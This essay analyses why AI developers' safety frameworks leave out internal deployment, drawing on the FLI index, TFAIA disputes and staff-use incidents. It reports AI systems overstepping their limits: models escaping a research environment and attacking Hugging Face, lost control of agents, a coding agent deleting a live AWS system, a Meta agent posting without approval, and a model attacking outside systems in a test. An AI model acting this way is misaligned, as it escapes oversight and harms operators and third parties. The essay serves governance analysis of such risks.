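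For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of seven experts graded nine companies in July. On safety frameworks, Meta received a C- and xAI a D. The index credits Google DeepMind with adding coverage of internal deployment to its framework, and it advises OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. Explicit coverage therefore seems to earn some credit, but the index does not grade it separately, and the difference between Meta and xAI has other causes too. The panel found that xAI had no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding".

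The index's evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so xAI's D cannot reflect the text that xAI adopted on 30 June. The nine companies it grades do not include Microsoft or Amazon, whose frameworks are two of those where silence matters most.

The institute's surveys, in which companies describe their own practices, offer more direct evidence. In the 2025 survey, the order of the columns indicates that xAI chose "No formal risk management requirements for internal deployments". It selected only one safeguard, keeping logs of all inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. In the same year, xAI removed internal deployment from its framework and then added a single sentence about it. xAI's framework therefore lacked rules on internal use, and the company reported few in practice, but Zhipu's answers show that the first does not always imply the second. Both companies' answers are self-reported, and xAI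 did not answer the 2026 survey.

### Disputes over ambiguous wording

No dispute over a framework's silence on internal use seems to have become public. The closest case concerns a safeguard that OpenAI had written down.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, it was the first launch the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the TFAIA by releasing the model without special safeguards. The group argued that a High rating required safeguards against the model itself, for example against deception or sabotage of safety research.

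OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed the model lacked this autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the model's safety report.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that he did not find the documents ambiguous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier commentary on the April 2025 version, matches the critics' reading. It treats cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment and mentions no second condition. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI acknowledged, on page 29 of its safety report,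 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. This makes OpenAI's reading look strained, though a court might still find it reasonable.

Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders could not easily have checked whether it complied, because the company had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

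Nobody with authority has publicly resolved the dispute. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no ruling appears to have followed by early December 2026. In practice, OpenAI decided what its own unclear wording meant when it wanted to release the model, which is the opposite of interpreting unclear wording against whoever wrote it. OpenAI has been preparing a new version of the framework since August, eWeek reported, but that work followed a different incident.

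The Midas Project made a second complaint in September. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, explain that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework provides for a risk tier in each of four categories, including loss of control. OpenAI then released a preview and a full version of GPT-5.6, followed by GPT-6 Astra, without assigning tiers to any of them. It answered that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the newer Frontier Governance Framework describes how its practices fit particular regulations. The disagreement is therefore about whether the newer framework contains promises of its own. xAI could face the same question about its two frameworks.

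OpenAI is open to this complaint because it was specific. If it had never mentioned tiers, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare with the system cards. Other companies may conclude that silence is safer, unless California demands more detail. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the TFAIA, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes at the start. Stelling and colleagues considered it legally unclear what counts as violating a framework.

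California's main action over conduct inside an AI company is instead a public nuisance lawsuit, which Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI on 16 November (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns experimental models that broke out of OpenAI's research environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while it trains and experiments with models, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided these allegations.

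The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not the TFAIA. An unfair competition claim can be based on a breach of another statute, so the TFAIA may still be relevant. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and failing to follow its own internal policies. A court could rule on whether the testing was a nuisance without deciding whether "deployment" in any framework includes use by a company's own staff.

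## Why open-weight and product-focused developers leave internal use out

None of the developers whose frameworks leave out internal use appears to have said publicly why. They have said which dangers worry them most, how they check products before launch and which other policies they have, and observers infer the reasons for the omission. For six possible explanations, the table separates what developers have said from what observers infer and gives a prediction for testing each one.

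| Explanation | What companies have said | What observers infer | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feared actor is an outside user | Weapons and cyber risks come mainly from misuse | Staff use seemed irrelevant | A company that adds a danger needing no outsider will address internal use |
| Nobody can take back published weights | Open releases need the toughest tests | Use before release matters less | Open-weight developers are silent and closed ones are not |
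| Product companies already had a launch review | They review risks before launch | They attached the framework to that review | Product companies are silent, and their rules use words such as "launch" |
| Other policies cover staff | Security and general AI policies apply across the company | The framework did not need to repeat them | Controls on staff use of AI exist before anything goes wrong |
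| The company's models trail the frontier | NVIDIA had no frontier models in development | Internal use seems to add little risk | Companies address internal use as they catch up |
| Silence keeps the freedom to use models early | Nothing | The whole explanation | Companies with the most to gain from early use are silent |

### An outside user as the main danger

The companies' own words support this explanation best. Meta expects weapons and cyber disasters to come mainly from hostile use of released models. The Frontier Model Forum says that safety frameworks focus more on misuse than risk management does in other industries, such as aviation, where companies mostly try to prevent unintentional failures. An AI company that worries about terrorists can easily overlook its own engineers' use of its models, whereas an aircraft maker trying to prevent accidents has to consider its own test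 pilots.

Meta fits the prediction because it wrote its main rules on internal use when it added loss of control to its framework. It considers that risk about as likely with internal deployment as with any other kind. xAI's February 2025 drafts also fit, because in them xAI promised safeguards before broad internal deployment only for loss of control.

A focus on products does not explain why Microsoft and Amazon leave internal use out. Both companies' frameworks have had an AI R&D threshold since February 2025, and a developer's own researchers are the people most likely to use its models to automate its research. Microsoft added loss of control to its framework in 2026 but still wrote nothing about use by its own staff.

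Perhaps a company can adopt a threshold without working out who would use the model. In its 2025 report to the Hiroshima process, Amazon gives misuse as its only example of the risks it manages, then lists automated AI research beside weapons and cyberattacks. The Forum's list of widely accepted risks includes "fully automating the AI R&D pipeline", almost the same words as the top level of Microsoft's autonomy scale. The phrase may have come from Microsoft, since the Forum was describing its members' frameworks. The members were settling on a shared list of dangers, and a company could accept a danger on that list without asking whether its own employees might cause it.

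### Nobody can recall published weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters later or withdraw the model. It can't do either once people have downloaded the weights, so an open-weight developer has good reason to apply its strictest checks before publication. Meta tests models hardest before an open release, and it would update a model's preparedness report if it changed the model's deployment from closed to open.

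But this argument supports a strict rule at release, and it justifies having no earlier rule only if staff have sole access to the model for a short time. If a developer publishes the weights two weeks after training, its researchers have little chance to get ahead because outsiders can soon run the same experiments, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a developer that waits six months.

The silent companies include developers of both open and closed models. Amazon wrote its framework when its main models were the Nova series, which it runs itself. It released Ergo's weights 22 months later. Zhipu publishes weights but reported five safeguards for internal deployment. Meta has detailed provisions on internal use but also lists open release as an option. Even in 2025, when its best-known models were the open-weight Llama series, its definition of "release" included internal deployment.

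A change in Meta's release plans may have influenced its framework more than its open-weight approach did. Tom's Guide's *Zuckerberg reveals Meta’s AI superintelligence breakthrough* reports that Zuckerberg plans to keep Meta's most advanced systems internal to prevent misuse. If Meta never releases its best models, a framework built around release would not cover them. Meta could therefore have added internal deployment to its framework because its plans changed, even if it was no more worried about its own staff than before.

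### The launch review

Large product companies generally have processes for approving launches. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, Microsoft has a launch readiness assessment, and Amazon's framework refers to "launch processes". The Frontier Model Forum describes safety frameworks as a layer of scrutiny on top of broader risk policies.

Companies may have added checks for catastrophic risk to the launch meeting because it already has an agenda and people with the power to block a launch. They can add three catastrophic risks to that agenda without creating a new procedure. There may be no such meeting when a research team starts using a partly trained model to write code.

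The habit of reviewing models before launch explains the frameworks' wording well. Cohere's final evaluation takes place when a model is "nearing launch", and Naver's 2026 framework has a "pre-launch impact assessment". Habit explains less well why the gap lasts, since Google DeepMind extended its pre-launch safety reviews to some internal deployments and Meta added internal deployment while keeping its launch review. Habit may explain why Microsoft left out internal use in 2025, but it is a weaker explanation for the same omission in the revision a year later, which Microsoft wrote with three new laws in mind.

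### Security and general AI policies

Of these developers, Microsoft can most plausibly claim to cover staff use elsewhere, through its Responsible AI Standard. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the company's work on agents increasingly focuses on giving them identities, limiting which tools they can use and monitoring what they do. These controls suit internal use much better than a single review before launch does. Amazon says its AI security builds on its company-wide security controls.

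Neither company has said that it left internal use out of its framework for this reason. If this was the reason, the company's controls on staff use should have been working before anything went wrong. Amazon is the better test of this explanation because it has disclosed more about how its staff use AI and about a failure that followed.

### How much staff use AI

The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and that it tracked adoption closely. The 80% figure is a goal and doesn't measure how many developers met it. According to Gizmodo, Amazon also steered employees towards Kiro, its own coding tool, and away from outside products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

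By November 2026, at least one Amazon team had gone much further. *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* (Goldberg, 2026) describes how thousands of autonomous agents wrote every line of code in a new Amazon product that imitates AWS services on a developer's own computer.

It is harder to know how carefully people check such code. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, that people rely on AI so heavily that "essentially they stop reviewing the code altogether". This is one person's impression, but if it is accurate, Amazon's rule that two people be involved in every code change protects less than it seems to.

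Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, estimated at Meta's LlamaCon event in April 2025 that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in Microsoft's repositories. Anthropic, which has rules on internal use, told Nolan in March 2026 that AI generated 70% to 90% of its code.

### Outages and exposed data

In December 2025, Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to an AWS system that customers used. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times' account, in which Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system, causing a 13-hour outage. Kiro reportedly had an operator's permissions, and AWS did not require a second person to approve its changes.

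Amazon blames "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected one AWS cost-tracking service in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Three employees told the Financial Times that another Amazon AI tool had contributed to an earlier outage. Amazon calls the report of a second AWS incident "entirely false".

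In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays reports that an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times corrected part of its original report.

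Meta had a similar problem the same month. The Information reported that an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. A second employee followed the advice. For nearly two hours, employees without authorisation could reach sensitive company and user data, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It confirmed the incident but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

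WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports another exposure at Meta, in which employee data in 45,000 tables, including full prompts and private conversations, became accessible inside the company. Meta was investigating and had no indication of improper access. This case is only loosely related, since nothing suggests that an AI agent caused it.

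These were operational failures, and none came close to a catastrophe. The reports show that staff use can do harm without a malicious user, and that a company's ordinary policies may not catch it in time. But people also cause outages without AI, and the reports don't compare how often each happens. They therefore don't show that AI has made such failures more common, still less that a model past one of a safety framework's thresholds would cause a disaster.

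The Kiro incident exposed a gap in Amazon's framework. The framework's two-person rule covers code that engineers add to Amazon's repositories, but an agent with access to a live system can delete that system without adding any code. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage.

The retail incident and the Meta agent incident are harder to prevent because, in each, a person carried out the harmful step after getting bad advice from an AI tool. Limiting the tool's permissions would not have stopped that person. A human in the loop is often the main safeguard for internal use, and it failed in both cases.

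Some people at Amazon evidently thought its safeguards were unfinished. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff that best practices for using generative AI were not fully established, according to a CNBC report cited by Roytburg. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shopping site. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements and told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers did not need senior colleagues to approve AI-assisted changes. In June, *'We may be flying blind'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described an AWS paper warning that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble.

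Amazon responded to these failures by adding safeguards after the Kiro outage and updating its internal guidance after the retail one. Fixing problems after they occur works well when the damage is small and reversible, but the Frontier Model Forum says that safety frameworks exist partly for harms that may come too quickly for a company to react. General policies can therefore be adequate for outages but a poor substitute for a rule on catastrophic risks from internal use.

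### Models behind the frontier

Meta applied its 2025 framework to upcoming models that matched or exceeded the most advanced existing ones. This threshold suits the risk of misuse by outsiders better than the risks of internal use, because a model that ranks fifth in the world can still speed up its developer's research.

NVIDIA fits this explanation best, since it had no frontier models in development when it wrote its framework. Meta is a counterexample. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, two of Meta's Llama 3 models were the best open-weight models at release, but Muse Spark lagged behind DeepSeek v4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, two open-weight models from about the same time, on most benchmarks. By this measure, Meta wrote its detailed rules on internal use after it had lost ground. It may have been preparing for the models it hoped to build, since the framework opens with Meta's aim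 of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

A company's staff may also use better models than the ones it makes. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon’s $1.8m Claude blunder shows AI’s runaway costs*, reports that Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed job that ran on Anthropic's Claude. Amazon's framework covers only the frontier models that Amazon develops, so it would not have applied to this job even if it had mentioned internal use. The same may be true of some companies' own coding tools, which can be built on another developer's model.

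### Freedom to use models early

If a safety framework doesn't cover internal use, the company can give a model to its staff as soon as it works. Early access is valuable, especially when the model can help build its successor. No company has given this as a reason, and none is likely to. The closest to an official statement is the Frontier Model Forum's remark that fixed risk standards could "handicap development" if competitors accept weaker safeguards. That remark is about how to set thresholds, but the same worry would apply to a rule that made researchers wait to use a new model.

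Amazon's behaviour is consistent with this motive, since it strongly promotes AI tools and its framework leaves staff free to use the company's own models before launch. Meta's behaviour also offers some support, because when it added internal deployment to its framework, it dropped the rule that confined a high-risk model to a core research team.

But Anthropic and OpenAI have at least as much to gain from early internal use as Amazon does, and both have written rules on it. Their rules leave a lot of room for judgement, which suggests that a company can keep most of its freedom without staying silent. Explicitly excluding internal use would give it even more freedom but would attract criticism.

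The wording alone cannot show whether a company wanted this freedom, because a company that deliberately kept its options open would publish the same text as one that never thought about internal use. Silence creates the freedom in both cases, and outsiders can object to it without proving intent.

### New law or a new view of risk

Either more advanced models or California's TFAIA could have prompted Meta's revision. Meta said in its announcement that more advanced models had led it to study how they behave with greater autonomy and whether its controls work. It did not credit the TFAIA, but the Act's influence is clear. The framework provides for reports to authorities on internal use, which the Act also requires. Meta also promises a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, which closely follows the Act's protection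 for whistleblowers.

Other parts of Meta's framework go beyond what the Act requires. California lets a company describe a fairly weak process for internal use, whereas Meta set a hacking test that can delay an internal deployment and listed warning signs for loss of control. Meta published the framework three months after the Act took effect and in the same month as its first Muse model, so the timing does not show why Meta covered internal use. The law probably explains the reporting duties, and a changed view of autonomous models probably explains much of the rest. Meta's plan to keep its most advanced systems internal could have contributed to both.

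Political pressure over internal use came after Meta's April revision of its framework, so it can't explain that revision, though it may influence the next one. On 7 August 2026, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg about Muse Spark 1.1, which had attacked an outside organisation's systems during a cybersecurity test. She argued that such incidents show the risks of deploying unreleased models internally, "even when strictly for testing and evaluation". She asked how the safety controls on Meta's internal models differ from those on its public versions, and who can approve a model with weaker refusals. Meta's framework does not answer either question in any detail. Osmonbekov notes that this incident and similar ones at OpenAI and Anthropic all happened during evaluations, so they are not evidence about everyday staff use.

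For xAI, the law is a better explanation than growing concern about internal use. xAI added its sentence on internal use in December, two days before the TFAIA took effect. Its next text, from June, lacks the sentence and uses the vocabulary of the EU Code. If xAI had become more worried about internal use, it would probably have kept the sentence and added a test or a safeguard. If the June text is a separate document for Europe, however, xAI never withdrew the sentence, and only the December addition needs explaining.

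Microsoft revised its safety framework in response to both a new law, the TFAIA, and a new risk, but still left out internal use, so neither is enough to make a developer cover it. The TFAIA's main duties may not apply to Microsoft yet, which could explain why the law had less effect there than at Meta.

A law can also draw attention away from internal use. Naver dropped its quarterly review in the same revision that adopted a category of high-risk services from South Korea's AI Basic Act, although the law was not its only reason. Companies seem to write about what their regulators ask about, which in California includes internal use.

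There are too few cases to rank the six explanations with confidence. Only Meta, xAI and Naver clearly changed how they treat models before release, and each changed several other things at about the same time. The cases are also not independent. The companies signed the same Seoul commitments and read one another's frameworks, and several belong to the same industry body, so they may have copied the omission from a common source.

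The next revision of Microsoft's framework could provide better evidence of why the company has left internal use out. If Microsoft adds a rule on internal use soon after training a model above California's computing threshold, legal duty will look like the main cause. If it adds the rule earlier, that would suggest a change in how it sees the risk. If it passes the threshold and still adds no rule, that would suggest it prefers to cover internal use in another document.
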